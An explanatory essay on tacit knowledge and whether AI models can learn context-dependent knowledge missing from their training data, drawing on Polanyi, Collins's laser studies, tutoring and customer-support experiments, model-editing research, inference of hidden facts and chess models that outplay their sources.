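# Whether AI can learn tacit, context-dependent knowledge that is absent from training data

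## What is tacit knowledge, and how can it be missing from training data?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person or group uses but has not stated, or cannot fully state. For example, native English speakers hear at once that a sentence is wrong, but most could not give the rule it breaks. Knowledge is explicit when someone has set it down in words, rules, formulas or diagrams. The term "tacit" goes back to Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher. For decades, the idea interested mainly philosophers, sociologists of science and management scholars.

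Tacit knowledge now matters to artificial intelligence as well. AI models get most of their abilities from training data, which is the recorded text, images, actions or labels that developers use to set a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Yet much of what guides people's decisions is never recorded. A common claim is that models learn only what their data capture, so old datasets and changing social circumstances leave a gap that only human judgement and feedback can fill. This claim combines several theses that are not equally plausible. Separating them requires a clear idea of what tacit knowledge is and how a dataset can come to lack it.

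Gourlay, in *‘Tacit knowledge’*, counted eight different uses of the term in empirical research and argued that some of them cover things people know explicitly.

### Polanyi, Ryle and Dreyfus

Polanyi opened his book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) by writing that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can recognize a familiar face among a million, but we usually cannot say how. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) recall his follow-up example, a police kit of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines that a witness uses to assemble a likeness. The kit lets the witness communicate the face, but she has to match each drawn feature against the face she remembers, and she cannot explain how she does that either.

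Polanyi explained his slogan, "we can know more than we can tell", by saying that we attend to one thing while relying on others that we do not attend to. Someone driving a nail attends to the nail and relies on the feel of the hammer in the palm. A pianist who starts attending to his fingers falters. Thornton points out in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that the slogan is still ambiguous. It could mean that we cannot put everything we know into words at one time, or that some of it can never be put into words.

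Management scholars later disagreed about a similar point. Nonaka and Takeuchi held that firms can convert tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge through metaphors, concepts and models. Tsoukas objected that skilled people can display such knowledge but not convert it. The disagreement matters less for machine learning than it might seem, because a camera can film skilled people displaying what they know.

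In a 1945 paper to the Aristotelian Society, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew a related distinction between knowing a fact, such as that London is in the United Kingdom, and having an ability, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle. His opponents held that abilities consist of knowing facts or rules, which the skilled person consults. Ryle replied that some skill must work without consulting anything, because otherwise there would be an infinite regress. If acting intelligently always meant first consulting a rule and then applying it, a person would have to pick the right rule and see that it fits the case, which can be done well or badly. Doing it well would require another rule, and that rule another, so nobody would ever get as far as acting.

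The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned this line of thought against the AI of his day, much of which consisted of programs whose symbols and rules people had written by hand. In his 1972 critique, as Chuma and colleagues summarise it, he argued that such programs would fail because skilled performance rests on embodied, situated know-how that rules cannot capture. Beginning typists, for example, learn rules about the keys, but skilled typists slow down if they go back to following those rules. The sociologist Harry Collins accepts this observation but denies that much follows from it. In passages that Thornton quotes, he replies that the slowing down is a fact about human beings, and that an automatic machine could scan a printed page and type it out at least as fast as any typist.

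Dreyfus argued against relying on written rules. A model that learns from millions of examples does not need anyone to write the rules down, so his argument does not apply to it without a further premise. The same is true of the economist David Autor's later use of Polanyi to explain why some jobs are hard to automate.

### Collins's three kinds

Since 1970, Collins has studied how scientists learn from one another. His book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) sorts tacit knowledge by what keeps people from making it explicit, and he summarizes this classification in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers.

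Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but it goes unsaid because someone is keeping it secret or does not realise that another person needs it. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) gives an example from Glasgow University, where physicists were trying to repeat a Russian measurement of how slowly the vibrations of a sapphire crystal die away. The Glasgow group pumped air out of its vacuum chamber for about two and a half hours before each run. A visitor from Moscow took half that time, because a poorer vacuum was good enough for everything except the final measurement. This is easy to explain, but published reports don't tend to mention the pressure of trial runs.

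Somatic tacit knowledge is skill held in the body, such as balance or touch. Riding a bicycle is the standard example, and Polanyi even gave a formula for it. A rider who is tipping over at an angle α must steer into a curve on that side, with a radius r that depends on the speed v:

r ∝ v² / α

To stay balanced, a cyclist who doubles their speed at the same tilt must make a turn with four times the radius, and one who tilts twice as far at the same speed must halve the radius. No human can ride by calculating this, but a robot with much faster reactions might, and Collins concludes that this aspect of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all".

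Collective tacit knowledge is knowledge that a community holds and a person acquires by taking part in that community. In Collins's example of a master baker, a machine can do much of the baker's work but can't judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. That standard belongs to the people who make and eat the bread. Collins also gives an example from martial arts, where smashing an opponent's head with a baseball bat would win the fight but still be the wrong move.

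Collins thinks people can in principle make relational and somatic tacit knowledge explicit but, "as far as we can foresee", cannot do the same for collective tacit knowledge. He adds that some genius may change this tomorrow. He also stresses that the three kinds usually occur together, so a craft such as baking is never purely one of them.

Thornton objects to the way Collins handles the bicycle example. He argues that a rider's knowledge doesn't become less tacit because a robot somewhere else follows a formula, and he thinks Collins has slipped from talking about the rider's knowledge to talking about the task of riding. This seems fair as a point about human knowledge. For machines, though, the task is the right thing to look at, because the question is whether some record contains enough for a system to do it. That doesn't depend on whether the rider can explain how she rides.

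### The laser that needed a short lead

Collins became known for a study that began as his master's thesis. In 1970 he came across a research group trying to build a transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. A laboratory in Quebec had built the first one, and journals had published good information on how to make another. Collins later visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to do so. A working TEA laser was easy to recognise because its infrared beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. Groups that relied on the published articles built devices that looked like lasers but did not lase.

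In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explains that the problem was the length of the wire, or lead, that carries current from a large, heavy capacitor (a device that stores electric charge) to the laser's top electrode. Anyone working from the circuit diagram naturally stood the capacitor on the bench, which made the lead long. A long lead has a high inductance, meaning it opposes rapid changes in current, and this laser needs a sudden burst of current. People who had spent time in a laboratory with a working laser built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, as they had seen others do.

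The circuit diagram was correct, but it didn't include the one fact that decided the outcome, which was how long the wires were. By convention, a circuit diagram shows which parts connect to each other and leaves out wire length.

In *Changing Order* (1985), which the course page *Collins* quotes at length, Collins concluded that no scientist had built a working laser from written sources alone, or with the help of a middleman who had not built one. Even scientists who had built a working laser could rarely pass the ability on without extended contact, and sometimes could not pass it on at all. Learners could not tell whether they had the knowledge they needed until they tried to build a laser.

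The teachers did not necessarily know about the lead either. In the early days, scientists copied existing designs, including the short leads, without knowing why the length mattered. Thornton asks in what sense this counts as knowledge, since they had copied the short leads without being sensitive to their length. Collins's general answer to such doubts is that knowing something means knowing how to do it, and these people could build lasers.

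Physicists later understood that the matter was one of inductance, and could then explain it in a short sentence. Collins describes this as a common path. As a field matures, its members come to recognise things they did not know they knew, and can then explain them to others without meeting in person. Alternatively, someone builds the whole procedure into equipment that works when switched on.

A model trained only on the articles and circuit diagrams of the time would have lacked the length of the lead, just as their human readers did. But a photograph of a working laser would have contained it, and so would a drawing with measurements, even if the photographer had no idea that it mattered. Identifying the lead as the important detail would be a further problem, and would probably take pictures of several lasers, some that worked and some that did not. The case is therefore good evidence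 that people left something important out of their records, but no evidence that it could not have been recorded.

### How a model gets its knowledge

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of parameters. The first stage of its training, called pre-training, uses an enormous body of text cut into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, and the model returns a probability for every token that might come next. The program then looks up the token that did come next and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7; if it gave only 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the total is

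L = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

where the sum runs over all positions t. The program nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this across the whole body of text.

A model can learn a rule of grammar, or of anything else, that nobody has ever put into words, because whatever helps it predict the next token lowers the penalty. Many models that classify images or control robots learn the same way, but they predict labels or recorded actions instead of the next token.

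Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. A developer might train the model on several thousand answers by specialists, or ask people to compare pairs of answers and then train the model towards the ones they prefer. People's ratings, comparisons, labels and corrections are called human feedback. Rewards can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs.

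The last source of information is the prompt, the material a model receives when someone uses it. A user may paste in a contract, or the surrounding software may fetch this morning's news. The prompt can therefore provide facts that did not exist when training ended. It ordinarily does not change the model's parameters, so the model does not retain the prompt's contents unless another part of the system stores them and supplies them again.

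A gap in the pre-training text therefore matters in practice only if neither fine-tuning nor the prompt fills it. For example, a photograph that the user attaches might show the length of the laser's lead even if no document in the model's training data mentions it.

### Four ways of being missing

Collins classifies knowledge by why people have not put it into words. His categories don't match the reasons knowledge is missing from datasets, so it helps to distinguish four situations.

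People may show tacit knowledge in their behaviour without ever stating it. Grammar is the clearest case. Collins lists forming acceptable phrases among the things people do without knowing how. Yet every page of fluent prose follows rules that its writer could not list, so such prose provides plenty of evidence of the rules without stating them.

Tacit knowledge may depend on hidden context, meaning circumstances that influenced a recorded decision but are missing from the record. Suppose a hospital's files show that a doctor kept a patient overnight although all the test results were normal. The doctor knew that the patient lived alone and had fallen twice that month, but recorded neither fact. A model trained on these files may link the decision to something irrelevant that is on file, such as the day of the week.

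Knowledge can also be missing because the world has changed since someone made the record. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contain little or nothing, so a law passed later is missing. The broader term is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the cases it is now used on. For example, a word that was polite twenty years ago may now be an insult. In such cases the record was once accurate, and it may contain no sign that it is now out of date.

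Finally, some knowledge is never recorded. Bodily skill is often of this kind, although the boundary is not sharp. In the sapphire experiments, the crystal hung in a loop of thread that needed the right amount of grease. The Moscow group wrote in their book that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important, but they gave no amount, and Collins notes that there is no vocabulary for one. A Glasgow physicist judged from the band of grease the thread had left on the crystal that there was slightly too little, and said there was "a feel for what's enough". The book also had a diagram of a crystal on a very short suspension, which turned out to be good practice, but a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic. A fact may therefore be recorded without its importance or exact degree. Talk inside closed groups also goes largely unrecorded, and Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language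 Models and Scientific Discourse* that scientists form many of their early judgements there.

Tacit knowledge can thus be present in training data, which are full of grammar even though few speakers can state its rules. Other knowledge is missing even though it would be easy to write down. The articles that the unsuccessful builders followed left out the length of the lead, which would have fitted into half a line of print. Experts' inability to explain a skill is therefore, on its own, weak evidence about whether a model could learn it.

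### A truism, a weak claim and a strong claim

"A model learns only what its data capture" can mean at least three things. One is the truism that a model's abilities come from its training data and rewards, together with whatever the prompt adds. People also learn from what they see, hear and do. The truism implies no particular limit, because it leaves open how much a given body of data captures. As the grammar example shows, data can capture a good deal more than anyone has stated in them.

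The weak claim is that existing data lack something that people know and the task requires. This has to be tested empirically for each dataset and task, and the TEA laser case shows that it is sometimes true. When it is, the obvious remedy is to record more, such as photographs as well as diagrams, doctors' reasons for their decisions, or more recent text. This may be expensive or intrusive, and people may refuse to cooperate, but these are practical obstacles.

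The strong claim, that no data could supply the missing knowledge, needs an argument from principle, and the classic texts provide less of one than their reputation suggests. Polanyi's example is a face that we can recognize but cannot describe, yet any photograph of the face records it. Ryle's regress argument rules out the view that skill consists entirely of consulting rules, but it leaves open whether a learner can pick up a skill from examples. Collins's account of collective tacit knowledge offers the best candidate for an argument from principle. If people acquire this knowledge only by taking part in a community, and the community keeps revising its standards, then any record might be incomplete and out of date. But Collins limits his claim to what we can now foresee. He also asks whether people can make the knowledge explicit, which is a stricter requirement than leaving enough traces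 for a machine to learn from.

A model's failure at a task may support the weak claim about that model's data, if the fault does not lie in the model or its training. It supports the strong claim only if there is reason to think that a model trained on any other dataset would also have failed. One clear success by a model trained on recorded data refutes the strong claim for that task.

Neither claim shows that people can supply the missing knowledge. The doctor on the next shift, for example, does not know why the patient stayed overnight either, unless somebody tells her.

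## Can a model learn from behaviour what experts cannot put into words?

A language model can learn grammar from the prose of people who could not state its rules. Professional skill is harder to learn this way because there are far fewer records of experts at work than pages of fluent prose. For a long time, developers who wanted a program to do an expert's job asked the expert how to do it rather than trying to learn from such records.

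### Asking experts for their rules

In the 1980s, developers built expert systems, programs that reached conclusions by applying hundreds or thousands of "if…then" rules. A medical system might contain the rule "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, then consider meningitis". The developers got the rules by interviewing specialists. Expert systems helped people diagnose diseases and make loan recommendations, but had limited commercial success (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024, *The Economics of Generative AI*).

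Experts could not state all the rules they used. An interviewer can write down only what the expert says, so if the expert leaves out something she doesn't know she does, neither of them will notice. The gap appears later, when the program gets wrong a case that she would have got right. The developers can then ask her about that case and add a rule, but she may not be able to explain it either. Interviews are also slow, because people have to conduct them, analyse them and organise the results. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, point out that the results may be out of date by the time anyone can use them.

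Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, argued that the same difficulty limits automation in general. A programmer has to understand the steps of a task before writing a conventional program to carry them out. But people do many things without knowing the steps, such as breaking an egg over the edge of a bowl, identifying a bird from a glimpse or writing a persuasive paragraph. Autor called this constraint Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain a change in the American labour market. Firms could spell out the procedures of bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive production, so machines took over much of that work. Sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60% of employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012. Employment grew in jobs that depend on judgement or on adapting to each situation, from management to cleaning.

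Autor's argument assumes that automating a task means telling a computer how to do it. He saw that machine learning does not require this, and called it an attempted "end-run" around the paradox. His example was recognising chairs. If a programmer defines a chair as an object with legs, a seat and a back, the program will miss chairs that have no legs or no back. If the programmer makes the back optional, the program will accept tables. A learning program instead uses many pictures that people have labelled to work out statistically which features make the label "chair" more likely.

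The people who label the pictures have to recognise a chair, which any child can do, but they don't have to define one. This is a much weaker demand than the one that held up expert systems. An expert who can't explain her decisions can usually still make them, and a learning program needs only her decisions and the information she based them on. (If hidden context keeps some of that information out of the record, the program may learn the wrong rule.)

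Autor was cautious about how far this would go. He reported that some researchers expected machine learning to be right on average while missing many of the most important exceptions. He also doubted that a program could infer from pictures what a chair is for. A traffic cone looks somewhat like a chair, and people rule it out by considering whether anyone could sit on it comfortably. This doubt is much less convincing now, because language models also learn from text, in which people often mention what chairs are for. The worry about exceptions is still reasonable, since rare cases provide few examples to learn from.

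### A guide drawn from tutors' replies

A language model can also describe in plain words a pattern it finds in examples, so researchers can compare its account of a skill with the experts' own. Cho and colleagues did this for maths tutoring in a preregistered study.

The study used 700 real conversations between tutors and pupils in the first to fifth grades, published by Wang and colleagues. Each conversation ends with a pupil's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. Wang's team then asked expert tutors how they would have replied. One pupil, asked how many cookies Mike has left after eating three of his four, answered ten. The novice called this a good try and awarded a point. The expert also praised the attempt, but then suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike eats.

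Wang's team had also interviewed four expert tutors in depth and turned their answers into a three-step guide. The tutor works out what type of error the pupil has made, chooses a strategy, and identifies the intention behind it. Each step comes with a list of options. Cho and colleagues treated this guide as the best account experts could put into words.

They then gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, 320 of the conversations in a prompt and asked it to extract the thinking process of expert maths teachers. The prompt included both the novice's and the expert's reply to each mistake, so the model could compare them. GPT-4o's training data ended shortly before Wang's team released their paper, so it could not have copied the experts' guide. A typical guide from GPT-4o had eight steps, such as acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. For comparison,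 GPT-4o also wrote one guide without any conversations and another from the conversations but with only three steps, the same number as in the experts' guide.

Cho and colleagues tested the guides in two ways. They had GPT-4o reply to the mistakes in 122 conversations that it had not used to write the guides. They also recruited people online who had never tutored maths, gave each one of the guides or none, and asked them to reply to five mistakes. After exclusions, 456 people remained. GPT-4o then scored every reply from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring it was. For its own replies, the average also included a score for how human they sounded.

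| Guide | GPT-4o's replies: points above its replies with no guide | Novices' replies: points below the experts' replies |
|---|---|---|
| No guide | 0 | 0.84 |
| Experts' guide, from interviews | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide, without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's guide, from conversations, three steps only | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's guide, from conversations | 0.72 | −0.09 |

GPT-4o's replies scored 0.246 points higher with the unrestricted guide from the conversations than with the experts' guide. Among novices, the difference was 0.517 points. Both differences were statistically significant. Novices who used the unrestricted guide scored about as well as the experts, though the true gap could plausibly be anything from 0.78 points in the novices' favour to 0.61 points in the experts' favour.

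### What the conversations added

Most of the advantage came from replies that scored as more caring. Among novices, the guide based on the conversations beat the experts' guide by 0.818 points on caring, while the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's own replies showed a similar pattern. A likely reason is the guide's advice to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort. About 60% of the replies from novices who used it opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% with the guide that GPT-4o wrote without conversations.

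Praising a pupil's effort is something experts can put into words. The experts' guide mentions encouraging and motivating the student, but only as items in two lists of about ten options each, where a novice can easily overlook them. GPT-4o may have learned from the conversations how prominent encouragement is in what experts do, which the interviews failed to bring out. But a list of clear instructions may also just be easier to follow than a menu of categories. The format does seem to matter, because when GPT-4o had the same conversations but had to keep to three steps, its guide helped novices no more than the experts' guide did.

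Cho and colleagues also tried replacing the guide with general tips on correcting students from the websites of two American colleges. GPT-4o's replies scored about as well overall with these tips as with the guide from the conversations. The tips did particularly well on caring but worse on usefulness, one set by 0.404 points and the other by 0.603. When GPT-4o could search a larger set of 420 conversations, its guide beat both sets of tips overall. The conversations therefore seem to have contributed something specific to teaching maths. Experts may be able to state much of it, though, since their own guide was not significantly less useful.

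Comparing GPT-4o's guides written with and without conversations shows most clearly what the experts' behaviour added. Without conversations, its guide only matched the experts'. Adding them raised the scores of its own replies by 0.284 points and of the novices' replies by 0.571 points. Guides based on one to three conversations gave unstable results, around or below the level of the experts' replies, while guides based on more conversations stayed above that level. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4o was learning from the conversations and not just repeating what it learned in training.

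The result was less clear with newer models. Cho and colleagues repeated the test of model-written replies with Anthropic's 2025 models Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The guides written from conversations again beat the experts' guide, but were not significantly better than guides the same models wrote without conversations. Perhaps these models had already learned this much about tutoring from their training data. An older and weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, wrote guides that did not improve its replies.

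Because GPT-4o wrote the guides and also scored the replies, it might have favoured its own style. Cho and colleagues had another company's model, xAI's Grok 4 Fast, score the replies again, and the main results held. They also asked eight people who had tutored maths to rate a sample of 40 replies. The correlation between their ranking and GPT-4o's was 0.71 overall, where 1 would mean the same order. It was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, so GPT-4o's scores are a more reliable measure of how caring a reply sounds than of how useful it is.

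The experts' own scores are a further reason for caution. Their replies scored only about 0.04 points above GPT-4o's replies with no guide, and 0.675 points below its replies with the guide from the conversations. The guide may combine the strengths of many experts, and so lead to better replies than any one of them usually writes. Or the scoring may reward explicit praise more than good tutors would, in which case a high score is a poor sign of expert skill. The study did not measure how much pupils learned, which would help to decide between these explanations.

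### Support agents and their best colleagues

In some jobs, researchers can measure performance by results rather than ratings. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large business-software company that was introducing an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The assistant monitored customer chats and suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not.

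On average, the assistant increased the number of issues that agents resolved per hour by 15%. The gain was 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The most skilled and experienced agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

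One would expect this pattern if the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, who would have little to learn from it. But it could also appear if the assistant merely wrote clear English or knew the product well, because beginners have more to gain from any competent help.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also have more direct evidence. When software faults unexpectedly cut off the assistant, agents who had been using it were still more productive than they had been before they got it, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely. They had evidently learned something they could use without help. The researchers also compared chats from before and after the assistant arrived, and found that less skilled agents had begun to write more like highly skilled ones. They call this evidence suggestive, which seems right, because the assistant also improved agents' English, particularly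 among international staff, and that could account for some of the similarity.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Customer service agents had an AI assistant mainly for diagnosing a customer's problem and proposing a solution. They responded faster and took a larger role in the conversation, even later in the chat, when they no longer had the assistant. They might have picked up good habits from it, but a well-organised start to the chat could also explain the later effect.

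The call-centre study is also relevant to Autor's worry about exceptions. The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, which agents had seldom met but which appeared often enough in its training data for it to learn from. It sometimes made no suggestion on topics with too little data. When a problem is new to everyone, a person has to solve it before there is any behaviour to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that even the best agents followed the assistant more closely over time, although this slightly lowered the quality of their work. If the best agents contribute fewer solutions, later versions of the assistant may be worse at new problems.

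### A rule or a store of examples?

A model that gives good answers may have learned a rule that applies across many cases or memorised many separate cases. A rule is more likely to work in a new situation. In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a test to tell these possibilities apart, and he used the term tacit knowledge for rules that pass it. His term concerns how a system holds a rule, not whether anyone can put the rule into words. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in this sense, although Davies denied that neural networks could.

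Davies placed tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity. An expert system has explicit knowledge because it looks up rules someone wrote into it. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour matches the rule, however it produces that behaviour. For example, a program that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform both to the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and to the rule that slitted pupils do. Its answers on those pictures don't show which rule it uses, if either.

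Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge, and Budding explains them with an imaginary network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin". The first, semantic description, is that the network's inputs and outputs stand for something, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower do. The second, causal systematicity, is that one mechanism inside the network produces all the answers that depend on the same fact. Every sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower should go through one mechanism, and every sentence about the location of the Brandenburg Gate through another. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would fail this condition, even if all its answers were correct. The third condition is that inputs with the same meaning share some physical property that sends them to the same mechanism. This is called syntactic structure, though it has nothing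 to do with grammar here.

Davies thought neural networks fail the condition of syntactic structure. They represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with context. The word "coffee" produces slightly different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no single property that all sentences about coffee share. Without such a property, Davies argued, different sentences may set off different processes, and the network will not be causally systematic either.

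Budding replies that this condition is stricter than necessary. Language models turn words into embeddings, long lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. She argues that this similarity can replace Davies's shared property, because it makes the network more likely to process related inputs in the same way. Someone who sides with Davies could object that similar inputs might still take different routes through the network. This is an empirical question, and Budding's main evidence on it is an experiment that Meng and colleagues published in 2022.

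Researchers looked for where GPT-J, an early language model, held a fact. They disrupted the activity inside the network until it gave the wrong answer, then restored the activity piece by piece until the right answer came back. They then changed the parameters at the place that seemed to matter most. In Budding's example, an edit makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, and the model then also states that people pass the Brandenburg Gate on their way to the tower. Such edits usually changed the answers to paraphrases as well, and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, an edit should have affected only the sentence it targeted.

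Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases, and some disturbed unrelated answers. Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the method may not reliably find where a model stores a fact. Budding also leaves aside whether "knowledge" is the right word for something that may involve no concepts or beliefs.

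The experiment supports her view that a network can use one mechanism for many differently worded inputs. But people have often written down where the Eiffel Tower is, so the experiment provides little evidence about skills that experts cannot explain. A comparable test for tutoring would be to find what makes a model offer a hint instead of the answer, alter it, and see whether the model's replies to many different mistakes change together.

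## Can a model infer what none of its training documents states?

A model can learn directly that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris because thousands of documents mention it. Other facts can be inferred from many documents together even though no single document states them, just as police can use the evidence in a file to identify a burglar whom no witness named. If models can combine information in this way, they may be able to learn things that nobody has written down. According to one well-known argument, a model trained only on text could never do this.

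### The octopus argument

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They imagine two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns which messages tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

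The octopus replies convincingly for a while, because much small talk is predictable. If A describes a new catapult for coconuts, the octopus can reply that this is a great idea, as B used to do with such news. Then an angry bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't work out what to advise. Bender and Koller define meaning as a link between words and something outside language, such as what the speaker wants to get across. The octopus has seen only the words, and reading more messages would not show it the link.

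They limited this claim to systems that learn from text alone, and accepted that a system might learn some meaning from text paired with something outside the text. Many current models also train on images and human feedback, so strictly speaking, the argument does not cover them.

Those who think a model can do this usually argue that text reflects facts about the world that it doesn't state. Suppose one letter mentions a morning train from Lyon that reaches Paris before lunch, and another mentions a long flight from Paris to Tokyo. Neither gives the cities' locations, but thousands of such remarks are consistent with few arrangements of the cities on a globe. A model that has arranged them correctly will predict the next remark better, so training favours that arrangement. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) cites Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that a language model's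 embeddings of place names contain a rough map of the world. Projecting the embeddings onto a suitable plane puts the names about where the places are.

The octopus also had unusually little text to learn from. If hundreds of islanders had written about fending off bears, it could have given a useful answer, and a present-day chatbot gives sensible advice when someone asks A's question. Bender and Koller could reply that the chatbot still doesn't understand its advice. That may be right, but a gap in training data matters in practice when it makes the answer wrong, and an answer can be right whether or not the model understands it. A question whose answer appears in none of the documents is a harder test.

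### Naming a city from its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots*. They gave a well-known city a meaningless label, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and wrote thousands of short documents about its distance or direction from other cities. No single document was enough to identify the city. For example, a distance of 16,900 km from Sydney fits every place on a huge circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city narrows the circle down to two points, and a third distance usually decides between them.

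The researchers used five hidden cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos). Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so the model could not answer by naming a close neighbour. The researchers also added random errors to the distances so that they would not match figures the model had memorised. They fine-tuned ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples for each hidden city. None of the examples included a question about which city it was.

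When asked afterwards, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They could also use the answer in a further step. When asked which food people commonly eat in the hidden city, with foods from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, they gave the correct food an average probability of 57%.

GPT-3.5 essentially failed when it received up to 200 of the documents in a prompt, instead of being fine-tuned on them, and had to answer without reasoning step by step. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had inferred the city during training, rather than recalling the individual distances and solving the puzzle when asked.

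GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is and what people eat there, so it only had to infer that the label referred to Paris. Another task relied less on such knowledge. Each document gave one input and one output of an arithmetic function named with a random string of letters. For a function that divides by three and rounds down, a document might show only that 19 becomes 6. The fine-tuned models could then write correct definitions of most of the simple functions, including additions of unusual numbers, such as x + 883, which probably appeared rarely in their earlier training. They had more trouble with functions that both multiply and add.

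In a third task, each training document gave the result of one coin flip, and the models had to learn how biased the coin was. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The models were poor at stating the bias outright, but they had learned something about it. Those trained on the 80% coin gave "80%" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did, and this difference was enough to sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly.

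Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable. It was weakest when the documents mixed two functions and named neither, although even there the models did better than chance. The researchers also wrote the documents specially for their experiments. In ordinary text, the clues to an unstated fact are fewer and surrounded by irrelevant material, which should make the inference harder. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both models, and its average error in predicting distances was about 180 km, compared with 280 km for GPT-3.5. Both models are now old, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do. They do refute the claim that a model can learn only what its training documents state.

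### Doing better than the people it imitates

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model trained to predict people's chess moves can play better than the best of those people. They used games from Lichess, a free chess website that gives each player a rating, and trained three small models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The training data contained only the moves and result of each game, without the rules, the board positions or the players' ratings.

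The first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player they had learned from. They did so only at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how a model picks from the options it considers possible. If the model gives option i the probability p_i, then at temperature τ it usually picks that option with probability

p_i^(1/τ) / Σ_j p_j^(1/τ)

Suppose 60% of players find the right move in some position, and the other 40% divide evenly among four mistakes. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly gives the right move a probability of 0.6 and each mistake 0.1. At a temperature of 1, it picks the right move 60% of the time, as the players do. At a temperature of 0.5, the formula squares each probability, which gives 0.36 for the right move and 0.01 for each mistake. These add up to 0.40, so the model picks the right move 90% of the time. At a temperature close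 to zero, it always picks the most common move, which in this position is the right one.

In effect, the model plays the move that would win a vote among the players. The right move can win without a majority. If only 20% of players find it, it still wins as long as the rest are spread fairly evenly over ten different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in an idealised setting where all the players face the same positions, the model can't outscore the best player without this voting. At a temperature of 1, the model's expected score is the average of the players' scores, which can't be higher than the best of them.

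Most of the benefit came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly zero raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This makes sense in chess, where weak players often play reasonably for a while and then lose the game with one bad move. Different players blunder at different moments, so the vote removes their blunders.

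Voting does not help when players make the same mistake. If 60% play a losing move and 40% avoid it, the model at low temperature will play the losing move every time, and so do worse than a player chosen at random. This may be why the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. In positions that came up often enough to compare, the moves in its training data varied less than the moves in the data from weaker players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random errors.

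Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that the people whose text trains a language model also often share misconceptions about subjects they don't know well. They describe three ways a model could still outperform everyone it learned from, and study them with simulated experts who write short texts about invented people and places.

One way a model can know more than any of its sources is by, in effect, taking a vote among them. When 100 simulated experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model trained on their texts got more than 80% of the facts right.

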